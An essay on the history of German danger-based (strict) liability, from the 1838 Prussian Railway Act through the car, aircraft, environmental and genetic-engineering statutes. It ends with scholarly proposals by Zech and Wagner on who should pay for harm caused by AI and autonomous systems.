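# Germany's danger-based liability, from the 1838 Prussian Railway Act to proposals for AI

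## Railways, 1838 to 1884: how liability without fault entered German law

German law makes the people and firms that run certain dangerous technologies pay for the harm they cause, even when nobody was careless. This is called *Gefährdungshaftung*, or danger-based liability. Prussia enacted the first such rule for its railways in 1838. Later statutes extended the model to cars, aircraft, pollution and genetic engineering, and scholars and lawmakers have since debated whether it should also cover artificial intelligence.

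A railway could cause harm even when nobody had done anything wrong. A spark from a locomotive could burn a field of ripe grain even though the driver had done his job and the company had fitted the best spark guard available. A boiler could burst the day after a competent engineer had inspected it.

Under fault liability, the ordinary rule, the victim bears the loss unless the defendant caused it intentionally or carelessly. The victim normally has to prove this, and the burden of proof often decides the case because the party who bears it loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Lawmakers can help the victim by reversing the burden, so that the court presumes carelessness and the defendant avoids liability only by proving that he took proper care.

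Under danger-based liability, even proof of care does not help the defendant. The activity is lawful and usually licensed by the state, but its operator must pay when its special danger results in harm. Strict liability is the wider class of all liability without fault, and some of it is ancient. In *Risk and Strict Liability*, Brüggemeier (2012) includes in this class the innkeeper's liability for guests' property and the Roman rules on wild animals and on things that fall from buildings, and he reserves the term *Gefährdungshaftung* for liability for technical and industrial risks. He writes that German lawyers have consistently justified *Gefährdungshaftung* on the grounds that society may allow a risky innovation only if the risk-taker guarantees to cover victims' losses, that an enterprise can spread those losses through insurance and prices, and that it can reduce the risk.

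### Why fault liability failed railway victims

For centuries, fault liability had been adequate for coach collisions. Ernst's *General introduction* to a comparative history of traffic liability gives two reasons why train accidents were harder to handle this way. First, some accidents were unavoidable with the technology of the day, so nobody was at fault. Second, a railway was a very large organisation, so a passenger could seldom identify the employee at fault, and a signalman could not have paid for a derailment anyway. Suing the company instead was difficult wherever the law made employers liable for their staff only if they had chosen or supervised them carelessly.

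Prussia already had a fairly tough rule for road haulage. Ehlers (2014), in *Die Entwicklung der öffentlich-rechtlichen Gefährdungshaftung in Deutschland*, quotes the provision of the Prussian General Code of 1794 that made carters liable for loss caused by even slight fault, their own or their men's, but the rule still required fault. Ehlers attributes the departure from it to people's view of the railway as a new technology whose effects were not fully known and which was far more destructive than a cart.

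### Section 25 of the Prussian Railway Act

The Act of 3 November 1838 dealt mainly with licensing private railway companies. Prussia was then largely agrarian and had a single railway line, from Berlin to Potsdam, which had opened four days before the Act. The liability rule takes up two sentences in §25.

The railway company is liable, and the victim does not have to identify a driver or pointsman who was at fault or show that the directors chose their staff badly.

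The railway company is liable for all personal injury and property damage arising "during transportation" on the railway, whether to the passengers and goods on the train or to "other persons" and their things. Somebody hit at a level crossing was clearly one of these other persons, but it was contested whether the term also covered a farmer whose field had burnt.

The company escapes liability only if it proves that the injured person was at fault or that the damage came from an unavoidable external accident. The second defence is an early form of what later statutes call force majeure, an extraordinary outside event that nobody could have averted. A flood might qualify, but a boiler that bursts from a hidden flaw would not, because the cause lies inside the railway.

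Under the sentence that made the provision famous, the dangerous nature of the undertaking itself does not count as such an accident. Without that sentence, a railway could have argued that spark damage was unavoidable because steam engines throw sparks whatever precautions the company takes. The Act therefore left the company liable for harm caused by the typical dangers of a railway.

### Savigny's opinion

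The responsible minister had planned a milder rule, under which a company would be presumed at fault but could rebut the presumption. According to Brüggemeier, the change came mainly from a written opinion that Friedrich Carl von Savigny, the leading German scholar of Roman law, prepared for the Prussian Council of State. Savigny had shown little interest in liability without fault in his academic writings.

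Savigny seems to have built on an old Roman action, the *actio ex recepto*, which made sea carriers, innkeepers and stable-keepers liable for goods they took in from customers, regardless of fault, unless an act of God caused the loss. A railway likewise takes charge of people and goods. A government commissioner's statement in the Reichstag debates on the 1871 railway law, reprinted in Frantz's 1873 commentary *Die Haftpflicht der Eisenbahn-, Bergbau- und Fabrik-Unternehmer*, also suggests a link to carriers' liability. He said that the Council of State had taken the wording of the defence in §25 chiefly from the General Code's rule on shipmasters, who had to pay for damaged cargo unless they could prove inner spoilage or an external accident they could not have averted.

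Carriers' law could not justify making a railway company pay a farmer who had never bought a ticket, so Savigny needed a different argument, which Martín-Casals reconstructs in *Technological Change and the Development of Liability for Fault*. Savigny argued that the company should bear the damage from sparks because they often fly without anyone's fault and no one can prevent the damage. Factories and steamboats used similar machines, but he treated railways differently because tracks run over vast distances, where preventive measures cannot work, and because leaving the loss with the neighbours would amount to expropriating them for the company's benefit without compensation. The state had already taken land from owners and given it to the railways, so it was fair to hold the companies liable in return for that privilege.

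Landowners stood to gain from the Act. The historian John Kleeberg, whom Martín-Casals cites, calls it a law designed to benefit the Junkers, Prussia's landed gentry. Martín-Casals finds this too simple to explain how European countries chose their rules. In later cases, Prussian landowners got rather little from §25, which supports his view.

### What the courts and companies made of it

Judges applied the rule more widely than its drafters had intended. They extended it to injured railway employees, whom the drafters had considered, if at all, as people whose mistakes the company would have to answer for. This was a large extension, since Ernst reports that employees made up on average 76 per cent of those injured in German railway accidents between 1851 and 1879. The courts also applied §25 to horse-drawn vehicles on rails, which makes it harder to tie the rule closely to the new dangers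 of steam.

The courts were much less generous towards neighbours. They rejected landowners' claims where the railway had acquired its land by expropriation or had a contract with the owner. They also excluded consequential loss, and even the slightest contributory negligence by the victim defeated the whole claim. Martín-Casals writes that the courts rejected compensation on one ground or another in most cases.

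The biggest gap in §25 was that it let companies exclude their liability by agreement. For its first three decades, the strict rule was therefore optional for much of the harm it covered. Companies regularly excluded liability in their conditions of carriage and, once the courts had let employees claim, in employment contracts too. They could ask most of the people who were later injured to sign away their claims beforehand. The General German Commercial Code of 1861 restricted such clauses for the carriage of goods. A Prussian law of 3 May 1869, which Frantz prints in full, then barred railways from excluding or limiting in advance their liability for injury to passengers or anyone else.

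German track grew from 61 kilometres in 1835/36, none of it in Prussia, to almost 43,000 in 1879, of which almost 27,000 lay in Prussia. France, where the courts established a comparable liability only from 1896, built more slowly and had 17,440 kilometres in 1870. Brüggemeier concludes that the liability regime did not hinder the expansion. That conclusion seems safe, but nobody can tell from these totals how much faster or slower Prussia would have built under a fault rule. During most of the boom, the version of §25 in force also allowed companies to contract out of it, so the figures are weak evidence of how a mandatory rule would have affected an infant industry.

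### Sparks outside Prussia

Courts in states without a provision like §25 also heard claims for fields burnt by sparks from locomotives. In 1853 the court of appeal in Munich held a railway liable because, it reasoned, only an employee's negligence or inadequate precautions could explain escaping sparks. This was still fault liability, but the court inferred the fault from the fire. On 14 June 1861 the same court went much further and held that running a locomotive is in itself "necessarily a culpable act". Fault remained a requirement in name, but running a locomotive was now enough to establish it.

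This reasoning is hard to defend, because the Bavarian railway ran with official permission and it is odd to call a permitted activity culpable merely because someone carries it on. But the result came close to the Prussian one, and the judgment shows how badly judges wanted to compensate victims when they could do so only by finding fault.

Other German courts found a better basis in property law. A landowner could normally get an injunction against a neighbour who kept setting his crops alight, but not against a railway, because the state had authorised it. A court held in 1859 that neither the authorisation nor up-to-date spark guards gave the company a defence, and it compared the owner to someone whose land the state had expropriated. The Reichsgericht, the supreme court of the new German Empire, took the same view in 1886 and awarded damages even though it expressly found the company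 free of fault. These judges said openly what the Munich court had disguised, that the railway has to pay because it is allowed to run and the neighbour has to put up with it. This reasoning is very close to the modern justification for danger-based liability.

### The Reichshaftpflichtgesetz of 1871

Accidents to people prompted the push for a national law. In April 1868 the Reichstag of the North German Confederation forwarded to the chancellor a petition from Leipzig about accidents on railways and in mines and factories. In its official reasons, which Frantz reproduces, the government conceded much of the complaint. Victims could usually sue only the immediate wrongdoer, who as a rule had no money, and the compensation they recovered almost never made up for a lost breadwinner or a lost capacity to work. But the government declined to reform the general law of damages, because that would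 have meant reopening the whole law of obligations. It instead proposed a special statute for unusually dangerous undertakings, the piecemeal approach German lawmakers have taken to new technologies ever since.

Section 1 of the Reichshaftpflichtgesetz, the Imperial Liability Act of 7 June 1871, covered railways. If the operation of a railway caused death or bodily injury, the operator had to pay unless he proved force majeure or the victim's own fault. The operator was whoever ran the line as a business, so if the owner had leased it out, the leaseholder was liable. Passengers, staff and bystanders all had the same claim. The Act set no cap on damages, and §5 made any advance exclusion or limitation by contract void. Unlike the 1838 Act, it did not cover property damage. The drafters dropped this without explanation, and Prussian victims went on claiming for it under the old §25 until 1940.

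The bill left force majeure undefined. The government commissioner told the Reichstag that the phrase meant the same as Prussia's "unavoidable external accident" and that the bill used it only because the Commercial Code did. He said he could have recited numerous definitions but would not vouch for any of them as exhaustive, because what counted as force majeure could be determined only case by case.

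Under Section 2, by contrast, the owner of a mine, quarry or factory had to pay only if a manager, representative or supervisor had caused the death or injury through fault in carrying out his duties. The injured worker had to prove that fault. He got nothing under the Act if a fellow worker had caused the accident, or if nobody had.

According to Frantz, the official reasons for exempting industry from liability without fault were that care could usually prevent serious railway accidents, whereas mining accidents often came from natural forces that even the most careful control could not contain. A mine owner also could not watch over his many workers, and each miner went underground knowing that a comrade could kill them all by opening a safety lamp at the wrong moment. The drafters rejected the argument that factory wages already included a premium for danger, but still limited factory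 owners' liability in much the same way as mine owners'.

This reasoning contradicts Savigny's opinion. In 1838 railways had to pay without fault because precautions could not prevent the harm, whereas in 1871 they had to pay because precautions could prevent it, and mines were exempted because precautions there could not. The usual case for danger-based liability applies more strongly to mines if their dangers are uncontrollable. Brüggemeier gives a plainer explanation for the exemption, which is that heavy industry successfully resisted a proposal to extend the railway rule to other risky industries.

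Mining law also imposed liability without fault. Section 148 of the *Allgemeines Berggesetz für die Preußischen Staaten vom 24. Juni 1865*, the Prussian mining code, required mine owners to compensate landowners fully for damage to their land, regardless of fault or foreseeability. The rule did not cover injuries to miners, so someone whose house was damaged by a mine was in a much better legal position than a miner hurt in it.

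### Accident insurance replaces the lawsuit

Section 2 did not settle the matter. In 1880 *Die Haftpflichtfrage* ("The Liability Question"), a volume of expert opinions from the Verein für Socialpolitik, an association concerned with social policy, still addressed the issue. In 1884 the Empire bypassed liability by making accident insurance, financed by employers, compulsory for industrial firms. An injured worker now claimed from the scheme and no longer had to prove anybody's fault.

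In *Incentives that saved lives*, Guinnane and Streb find that the scheme compensated workers and their survivors but was less successful at its other goal of limiting the growth in accidents. They blame the design of the law, which organised firms into mutual insurance groups and tied premiums more to the group's accident record than to the individual firm's. An employer who made his own plant safer therefore kept only part of the saving. The legal scholar Herbert Zech later drew on the model for autonomous systems, and anyone who borrows it has to deal with this weakness.

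The railway rule of 1871 continued to apply to passengers and bystanders. Together with §2, it helped create a market for private liability insurance in Germany. According to Brüggemeier, stricter liability produced demand for insurance, and the availability of insurance in turn made it easier for courts to make enterprises bear losses.

### Was the rule of 1838 really strict?

Martina Eckardt's economic study *The evolution of the German tort law in the 19th century* calls the Railway Act a complete break with a centuries-old German tradition of basing liability on negligence. Ehlers likewise classifies §25 as *Gefährdungshaftung*. Brüggemeier instead describes the regime of 1838 and 1871 as an "unrebuttable presumption of fault" on the part of the company or its staff. He adds that the concept of *Gefährdungshaftung* was unknown to German scholars and practitioners throughout the nineteenth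 century.

The sources from 1871 support his view. The official reasons refer to presumed fault, and the drafters argued for sparing the mines because fault could not be presumed there as it could with railways. That argument makes sense only if the railways' liability rested on presumed fault. Frantz, who wrote for practical men and left doctrine to the scholars, calls the company's defence a proof of non-fault. In his examples, a flood that breaks through an embankment is force majeure only if the embankment was built according to the regulations. The defence thus brought back the question of care, which the rule was supposed to exclude.

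In most cases, a railway company pays the same damages whether its liability is called strict or based on presumed fault. If it cannot rebut the presumption, it pays as if fault were irrelevant, even for damage caused by a spark from a perfectly maintained engine. The disagreement is about what people at the time thought they were doing, and Brüggemeier has the better evidence on that.

Ernst stresses a second weakness in the claim of a complete break. Liability without fault had existed since Rome, and in his view legislators merely applied a familiar instrument to trains. He is right that the instrument was old, but he understates how much its use changed. The Roman carrier was liable to customers for goods they had entrusted to him. Section 25 gave a claim to strangers who had entrusted nothing to the railway, and it did not let the railway use the danger of the machine as an excuse. That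 was new, even if the drafters explained it with old ideas. The first German statute with neither the carrier's contract nor the presumption of fault in its background was the car law of 1909, from which Brüggemeier dates modern *Gefährdungshaftung*.

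## Cars, aircraft, pollution and genes, 1909 to 1990: the model extended statute by statute

Germany had about 10,000 private cars and 15,000 motorcycles at its first official count in 1907. The Civil Code of 1900 had no rules for them, because its drafters had started work before cars mattered. Von Gadow (2002) explains in *Die Zähmung des Automobils durch die Gefährdungshaftung* that the car changed daily life far more than the railway had. Unlike a train, a car could turn up on any road from any direction. Many complaints about cars were really about reckless drivers.

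The Motor Vehicle Act of 3 May 1909 followed the railway law in imposing liability without fault. Its §7, now §7 of the Road Traffic Act (StVG), requires the keeper of a motor vehicle to pay for death, injury and property damage that occur "in the operation" of the vehicle. Von Gadow writes that fault liability overshadowed danger-based liability in legal practice until the mass spread of the car, which changed this because car accidents regularly involved private people going about their ordinary lives.

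### Why the keeper pays

The keeper (*Halter*) is the person who uses the vehicle on his own account and has the control over it that such use requires. The Reichsgericht developed this formula between late 1911 and mid-1913. Ownership does not decide who the keeper is, so someone who leases a car for several years is normally its keeper even though the leasing company owns it. A driver who is not the keeper is liable only for fault, but the law presumes it.

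The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Haftung bei Unfällen mit Elektrokleinstfahrzeugen im Straßenverkehr* (2026), a federal government bill on e-scooters, gives the modern reasons for making the keeper liable. Whoever benefits from an activity should bear its risk, and the keeper decides how many vehicles to run. A careful fleet company pays nothing for accidents under fault liability, however many vehicles it puts on the street. Keeper liability gives it an incentive to add vehicles only where the extra benefit exceeds the extra cost of accidents and of preventing them.

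The 1909 Act protected only people outside the car, mainly pedestrians. Passengers had to rely on contract law, and employees of a commercial keeper had to rely on accident insurance. According to Brüggemeier, lawmakers extended the protection in 1939 to paying passengers of public carriers, in 1957 to all paying passengers and in 2002 to passengers who travel free.

### From the unavoidable event to force majeure

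Under the 1909 Act the keeper was not liable if an "unavoidable event" had caused the accident. This meant in particular the behaviour of the victim, an outsider or an animal, such as a child running into the road, provided that both keeper and driver had taken the greatest possible care. A defect or failure in the vehicle never counted, so the keeper was liable if the brakes failed, even if he had just had them inspected.

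As with the railways, the defence made care relevant again. Brüggemeier dates modern danger-based liability from the 1909 Act, but he also remarks that the Warsaw Convention of 1929, which only presumed airlines to be at fault, came close to it. The comparison fits best where the vehicle had worked properly. Keepers evidently relied on the defence often, since von Gadow devotes almost ninety pages to the Reichsgericht's decisions on it.

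In 2002 the legislature replaced the unavoidable-event defence with force majeure, because it considered the old defence foreign to danger-based liability. Bezzenberger's *StVG-Schema* (2007) defines force majeure as an event wholly external to the vehicle's operation that nobody could have foreseen or prevented. A child running into the road does not qualify, because drivers have to expect children to do this. The old defence now applies only when keepers settle losses between themselves after a collision.

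The 2002 reform also made the keepers of trailers strictly liable, according to the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Haftung bei Unfällen mit Anhängern und Gespannen* (2020). It allowed victims to claim for pain and suffering under danger-based liability generally. Until then, road accident victims could claim such compensation only on the basis of fault.

### What counts as operation

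A car's keeper is liable only for harm that results from the vehicle's operating danger (*Betriebsgefahr*), the risk typical of running it. On one view, a vehicle is in operation only while its engine is acting on it. The prevailing view, according to a teaching outline from Universität Augsburg, is that a vehicle is in operation as long as it is in traffic and can endanger others.

The courts have applied this rule generously. The outline lists cases where they held a keeper liable for harm involving a stationary vehicle, a person who slipped after an accident, and a bite from a dog that a car had hit. The rule did not cover a mowing machine working in a field.

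The Federal Court of Justice interpreted a car's operation broadly in a judgment of 21 January 2014. A car parked in an underground garage with its engine off caught fire because of a technical defect and damaged another car. The court held that the damage had occurred in the car's operation, because the fire came from a defect in equipment the car needs to run. It did not matter whether such a fire broke out before, during or after a journey, or whether the keeper could have discovered the defect.

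### Caps and compulsory insurance

The railway law of 1871 set no maximum on the damages payable under strict liability. The 1909 Act introduced such a liability cap to hold down insurance premiums. Under §12 StVG, the ordinary limits are now €5 million per accident for death and injury and €1 million for property damage. These limits apply only to the strict claim, so a victim who can prove fault may still claim the full loss under the Civil Code.

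In 1939 Germany made liability insurance compulsory for car keepers, following Scandinavian and English models. Until then a victim could win a case against a keeper who had no money to pay the damages. Today the victim can also claim directly from the keeper's insurer.

E-scooters show why compulsory insurance is not enough by itself. Germany has required them to be insured since it allowed them on the roads in 2019, but the law exempted vehicles with a top speed of 20 km/h or less from §7 StVG. Victims therefore had to prove that the rider was at fault, even when claiming from the insurer. The insurance sticker identifies the keeper but not the rider, and with rented scooters the two are usually different people.

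### Aircraft

The Air Traffic Act of 1922 applied the car rule to aircraft without its defence, and with caps and compulsory insurance from the start. Under what is now §33 of the Air Traffic Act (LuftVG), the aircraft's keeper pays for harm to people and property on the ground even in cases of force majeure. This is the easiest of the German rules to justify, because people on the ground get nothing from the flight and can do very little to protect themselves.

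The Act requires an "accident", which the courts read to include more than crashes. Brüggemeier cites decisions that applied the Act to harm from low-flying aircraft, including a 1938 case about silver foxes and a 1981 case about a helicopter.

Airline passengers on international flights came under separate treaties. The Warsaw Convention presumed the airline to be at fault but capped its liability, partly to meet the supposed needs of a young industry. The Montreal Convention of 1999 makes the airline strictly liable up to a fixed amount per passenger. Above that amount, the airline can avoid liability by proving that it was not at fault.

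### Pollution

The Federal Water Act of 1957 made water polluters liable without fault, in a provision that is now §89. Liability does not require personal injury or property damage. A waterworks that has to close a well can therefore claim its financial loss, which most danger-based rules would not allow.

For pollution more generally, the victim's main difficulty was proving where the harm had come from. According to a bill in the Bundestag, victims had to prove fully which polluter had caused their damage, and most environmental damage came from the combined emissions of many sources. The bill proposed strict liability and a public compensation scheme. Hesse, North Rhine-Westphalia and the Greens started legislative initiatives, according to *Grundzüge des neuen Umwelthaftungsgesetzes* (1992), but the law that came into force on 1 January 1991 was based largely on a draft from the environment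 and justice ministries. It provides for liability but not the compensation scheme.

The Environmental Liability Act (*Umwelthaftungsgesetz*) of 1990 applies only to the kinds of installation listed in its first annex. The list, as printed in Gewerbeaufsicht Baden-Württemberg's *Umwelthaftungsgesetz (UmweltHG)* (2017), includes cement works, coal-fired power stations above 50 megawatts, and cooling towers with a throughput of at least 10,000 cubic metres of water an hour. The owner must pay if emissions that have spread through soil, air or water kill or injure somebody or damage property. Force majeure is a defence.

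Section 6 makes causation easier to prove. If people living near a cement works fall ill, they have to show that the works was capable of causing the illness in the circumstances, given the substances it released, their concentration, the weather, and the time, place and type of harm. The court then presumes that the works did cause it.

The owner can defeat the presumption by showing that he complied with the duties in his permit and that there was no disruption. If inspections required by the authorities found no sign of a breach, the court presumes that he complied. The presumption also fails if some other circumstance could have caused the harm. An owner who follows the rules thus remains liable without fault in principle, but the plant's neighbours have to prove causation in the ordinary way, which will decide the case for many of them. They can demand information from the owner about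 his equipment and emissions, subject to secrecy.

The cap is €85 million for death and injury and another €85 million for property damage from a single environmental event. If the claims exceed a limit, the court reduces them all proportionately. Owners of the more hazardous installations, listed in a second annex, must also show that they could pay, through insurance or a guarantee from the state or a bank. An owner who fails to do so risks up to a year in prison, although the Act leaves the start date of this duty and the amount of cover to a government ordinance.

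### Nuclear plants, drugs and genetic engineering

Nuclear law directs claims to the operator of the installation, so victims do not have to work out which supplier made the faulty part. The operator's liability has no cap.

Germany introduced drug liability in response to the thalidomide (Contergan) disaster, in which a sleeping pill caused severe birth defects. The drug company that puts a medicine on the market is liable for its harmful effects, even if nobody could have known of them at the time. The law is less strict about package leaflets, which have to reflect only existing medical knowledge (Zech 2013, *Gefährdungshaftung und neue Technologien*).

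The Genetic Engineering Act of 1990 makes the operator liable for harm caused by the properties of a genetically modified organism. It has no force majeure defence. If a modified organism causes harm, the court presumes that the modification was responsible.

The table shows the rules as they now stand. In all of them the victim's own fault can reduce the claim.

| Rule | Liable party | Protected interests | Defence | Cap | Insurance | Development risk |
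|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway (Liability Act, §1) | Railway operator | Life, health, property | Force majeure | Per person €600,000, or €36,000 a year as an annuity; generally €300,000 for property | Compulsory | Covered, but the rule was written for known dangers |
| Car (§7 StVG) | Keeper | Life, health, property | Force majeure; unauthorised use that the keeper did not carelessly allow | €5m for persons, €1m for property | Compulsory | Covered, but the rule was written for known dangers |
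| Aircraft (§33 LuftVG) | Keeper | Life, health and property outside the aircraft | None | Rises with the aircraft's weight | Compulsory | Covered, but the rule was written for known dangers |
| Environment (1990 Act) | Owner of a listed installation | Life, health, property | Force majeure | €85m for persons, €85m for property | Financial cover for some installations, details left to ordinance | Deliberately covered |
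| Genetic engineering (1990 Act) | Operator | Life, health, property | None | €85m in total | Financial cover, details left to ordinance | Deliberately covered |

### Known and unknown dangers

A development risk is a danger that science could not yet detect when the product or activity was introduced. Zech finds that hardly anyone discussed such risks under the railway, car and aircraft rules, because people already knew these machines and their dangers when the rules came in. Lawmakers designed nuclear liability for known dangers too, though it covers unknown ones as well.

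The rules on drugs, genetic engineering and the environment deliberately cover harm that nobody could have foreseen. Zech traces the two 1990 Acts partly to doubts about whether science could reliably identify risks. Lawyers then began to read the older water rule as covering unforeseeable harm too, which led the jurist Dieter Medicus to remark that a statute can be cleverer than its legislator.

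Product liability, the maker's liability for harm caused by a defective product, is more lenient about undetectable risks. The European directive of 1985 excused the maker if science could not have detected the defect. Member states could drop this excuse, but by 2011 only Finland and Luxembourg had done so for all products. Zech explains the difference by the purpose of each regime. Product liability makes up for the maker knowing more than the consumer, and the maker has no such advantage when the risk is undetectable. Liability for a technology also deals with the possibility that nobody knows enough about the risk. German law accordingly denies the excuse to makers of genetically modified products.

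Some economists of law object that liability cannot encourage precautions against a danger that nobody can detect. That is true of the specific danger, but Zech replies that liability can still influence behaviour if people can recognise that a technology may have unknown risks. A firm can then start on a smaller scale or spend more on research. Even if it does neither, somebody has to bear the loss, and it is hard to see why that should be the person who happened to be hurt.

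### One technology, one statute

German courts can interpret a danger-based liability statute generously, as in the case of the burning car, but they do not extend it by analogy to a technology it does not mention. In 1912 the Reichsgericht refused to apply the railway rule to aircraft, and people hurt by aircraft had to prove fault until the Act of 1922. Brüggemeier explains that lawyers regarded the special statutes as exceptions to the fault principle. Austrian courts do extend such statutes by analogy.

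German law covers an unknown risk only if it comes from a source that the legislature has already listed. Zech observes that this leaves gaps in protection for new technologies, where unknown risks are most likely.

Hein Kötz, a comparative law scholar, wanted to close these gaps. In a 1970 article and a 1981 expert opinion for the Federal Ministry of Justice, he argued for a general clause that would impose liability for any special danger. He complained that the law lags behind technology. The ten-year wait for an aircraft law supports him, as does the fact that steamships never got a danger-based rule. The differences between the existing statutes are also hard to defend, since nobody designed them as a system.

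The case of e-scooters is more ambiguous. Insurers counted 180,000 insured scooters in 2020 and 990,000 in 2023, while claims by injured third parties rose from 1,150 to 5,000. A conference of traffic lawyers called for reform in 2022. Four years later, on 9 July, the Bundestag passed the *Gesetz zur Haftung bei Unfällen mit Elektrokleinstfahrzeugen im Straßenverkehr* (2026). dpa-AFX's *Opfer von E-Scooter-Unfällen sollen leichter an Geld kommen* (2026) reports that the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, let it through on 25 September. The Act brings scooters under §7 StVG from the start of the quarter after its promulgation. The reform was slow, but a general clause might not have helped, because the legislature had expressly exempted slow vehicles. It also kept the exemption for tractors, whose accident figures had not risen, and for motorised wheelchairs, on social grounds.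 A court applying a general clause could not easily have made those distinctions.

The main difficulty with a general clause is defining "special danger". Risk depends on the probability and the size of the harm. A single car journey is very unlikely to kill anyone, but cars kill many people in total. A nuclear plant may run for decades without an accident and then cause a catastrophe. Under the existing statutes, courts do not have to decide how much risk is enough, because the legislature has already decided.

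American experience suggests that courts would struggle with the question. American courts could impose strict liability for "ultrahazardous" activities, and they did so for aircraft in the early days of aviation. Car accidents killed about 30,000 Americans in a single year in the early 1930s, but Brüggemeier reports that courts refused to apply strict liability to cars because they considered the drivers, not the cars, to be dangerous.

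A court also cannot cap liability or require a whole industry to carry insurance, and an operator may not learn that his activity is specially dangerous until he has lost a lawsuit. These are good reasons to prefer statutes, but they do not justify Germany's ban on extending them by analogy, because it is easier to judge whether a new machine is as dangerous as one the legislature has already listed than to define special danger from scratch. Reformers in Germany proposed both a clause to supplement the special statutes and one to replace them. China adopted the first design and Russia and Brazil the second, but Germany has adopted neither.

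## German scholars apply the model to autonomous systems, 2013 to 2020

In 2013 Herbert Zech, a professor of private law who had also trained as a biologist, proposed a liability rule limited to new technologies as an alternative to a general clause. He later adapted his reasoning to artificial intelligence.

### Uncertainty as a special danger

German legal writers recognise that an activity can be specially dangerous because harm is likely, because the harm would be large, or because the risk is uncertain. Zech based his proposal on uncertainty, which had already been one of the reasons for the Genetic Engineering Act.

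A court can decide which precautions to require against a familiar danger by comparing their cost with the harm they prevent, but it cannot do this for a technology it does not understand. The firm that develops or uses the technology usually knows more. If it has to pay for any harm that results, it must work out for itself how much care to take and whether the activity is worth continuing. Zech describes this as the state delegating the risk assessment to the party that causes the harm.

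Judges could try to reach a similar result under fault liability by demanding a standard of care that nobody can meet. But Zech points out that breaching a duty of care is unlawful, so people exposed to the danger could get an injunction, which would in effect ban a technology that society wants. Danger-based liability avoids this because the activity stays lawful.

Zech's main argument from fairness is that whoever gains from an innovation should also bear its risk. Patent law already assigns the gain to the innovator, but no general rule assigns the risk. Critics of liability for unknown risks object that competition may eliminate an innovator's profit and leave him with only the liability. Zech replies that a patent keeps imitators away, though he admits that it does not stop a rival from meeting the same need with a different product. His reply is therefore incomplete, but if the rival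 takes nearly all the sales, the innovator's product will injure few people.

His draft statute has three sentences. If a novel technology harms life, body or property, its "economic user" must pay. Liability ends 20 years after the technology first became known to the public, which matches the maximum term of a patent. The definition of a technology, modelled on patent law, is any instruction for achieving a result through a foreseeable chain of cause and effect.

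The economic user is a business that applies the technology or licenses it to others. A scientist who only develops it is not liable, because Zech does not want to impose liability for science. Consumers are also exempt, since they gain little from the innovation and have little influence over its risk. Zech uses the electronic cigarette as an example. Its patent application was published in early 2006, so under his draft the special liability for it would have ended in early 2026.

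The time limit makes the rule predictable, but it also excludes harm that takes decades to appear. Zech accepts this exclusion for the sake of legal certainty, and he does not include a presumption of causation either. The exclusion is a serious drawback because slow harms are among the hardest to foresee, as with asbestos, which people long thought harmless. The draft would also be hard to apply to software, because the 20 years run separately for each technical innovation. A robot that receives regular updates would soon contain some parts covered by the rule and others for which the 20 years had expired.

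### Which AI risks Zech names and whom he would make liable

Zech's next major proposal was a report for the 73rd Deutscher Juristentag, a congress at which German lawyers debate law reform. It asked whether the decisions of autonomous digital systems call for new liability rules. Zech (2021), in *Liability for AI*, draws on that report and sets out the policy behind it. He identifies three technical developments that create new risks, the same three that Zech (2020), in *Risiken digitaler Systeme*, had treated as current challenges for the law:

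- **Learning ability.** A system can change its behaviour in response to data, so its programmers no longer need to foresee every state it might enter. They also have less influence over what it does.
- **Robotics.** Older software mostly gave information to people, who then decided what to do. A robot can injure somebody without any human step in between.
- **Connectivity.** A self-driving car may rely on data from other vehicles or from a platform. If those data are wrong, the car that hits a pedestrian may not be the source of the error.

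Automation moves control of the risk from the user to the maker. Machine learning moves part of that control from the programmer to whoever trains the system, who may be the maker, the operator or a separate company. Zech, in *Haftung für künstliche Intelligenz*, treats even complex systems as tools, so he looks for the liable party among the people and firms behind them.

He would place strict liability for high-risk systems mainly on their makers. He considers existing product liability inadequate because the victim has to prove a defect, which in his view makes it negligence liability in effect. Among operators, he would hold strictly liable only those with special expertise, meaning firms whose main business is running digital systems. This would include a company with a fleet of automated vehicles but not a consumer who owns one.

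In 2013, Zech chose the economic user as the liable party, chiefly because that party benefits from the technology. His later work shifted the emphasis to control, placing liability on the party that controls the risk. The same firm is often liable under both tests, and Zech finds it almost unthinkable that somebody in full control of a risk would not benefit at least indirectly.

Opponents of strict liability fear that it will deter innovation, but Zech argues that without it, a state that knows too little about a technology to regulate it may feel forced to ban it. Strict liability lets a firm go ahead if it expects the benefits to exceed the harm. He would add liability caps so that firms can calculate and insure the risk. He also wants compulsory insurance or proof of financial cover, because otherwise a company with hardly any capital could take the profits and leave victims unpaid.

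### A worked example

Suppose a firm sends a delivery robot on a trip worth €10. Without precautions, the expected harm to other people is €20. The care a court would require costs €3 and cuts the expected harm to €12. A redesign that the courts don't know about costs €1 more and cuts it to €4.

| The firm's choice | Cost of precautions | Expected harm | Firm's result under fault liability | Firm's result under strict liability (also society's result) |
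|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No trip | €0 | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| Trip without precautions | €0 | €20 | −€10 | −€10 |
| Trip with due care | €3 | €12 | +€7 | −€5 |
| Trip with due care and redesign | €4 | €4 | +€6 | +€2 |

Under fault liability, the firm takes due care and keeps €7, while the people it injures bear the remaining €12 of harm. The redesign would only reduce the firm's profit to €6, so the trip goes ahead without it and society loses €5. Under strict liability, the firm would bear that €5 loss itself, but it could turn the loss into a gain of €2 by paying for the redesign.

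If the courts learned of the redesign, they would presumably require it, and fault liability would then give the same result as strict liability. If no redesign existed, a firm under fault liability would still make the trip at a loss to society, because it would have taken all the care the law requires, while a firm under strict liability would cancel it. Economists call this an effect on the level of activity rather than the level of care.

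All this assumes that victims can prove who caused their injuries and that they recover their full loss. The example also assumes that one company makes and runs the robot, although the maker and the operator may be different companies.

If the operator is strictly liable but cannot change the design, it will cancel the trip, and society will miss out on the €2. The operator could instead pay the maker for a better robot. With the redesign, a trip would leave the operator €3 before the cost of the improvement, so it would be willing to pay more than the €1 the improvement costs. Zech relies on such contracts to pass the incentive on to the maker. That is plausible for a fleet operator that can compare the accident records of competing robots, but much less so for a household buying its first one.

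If the maker is strictly liable, it can spend €1 on the redesign and save €8 in expected damages, but it cannot stop an operator from sending out a robot with a broken sensor. The operator's ordinary fault liability would therefore have to remain.

### Wagner's case for maker liability

Gerhard Wagner, who teaches private law and economics at the Humboldt University in Berlin, argues in his 2020 article *Verantwortlichkeit im Zeichen digitaler Technologien* ("Responsibility in the age of digital technologies") that liability should follow control. He argues that the maker has most of the control over an autonomous system.

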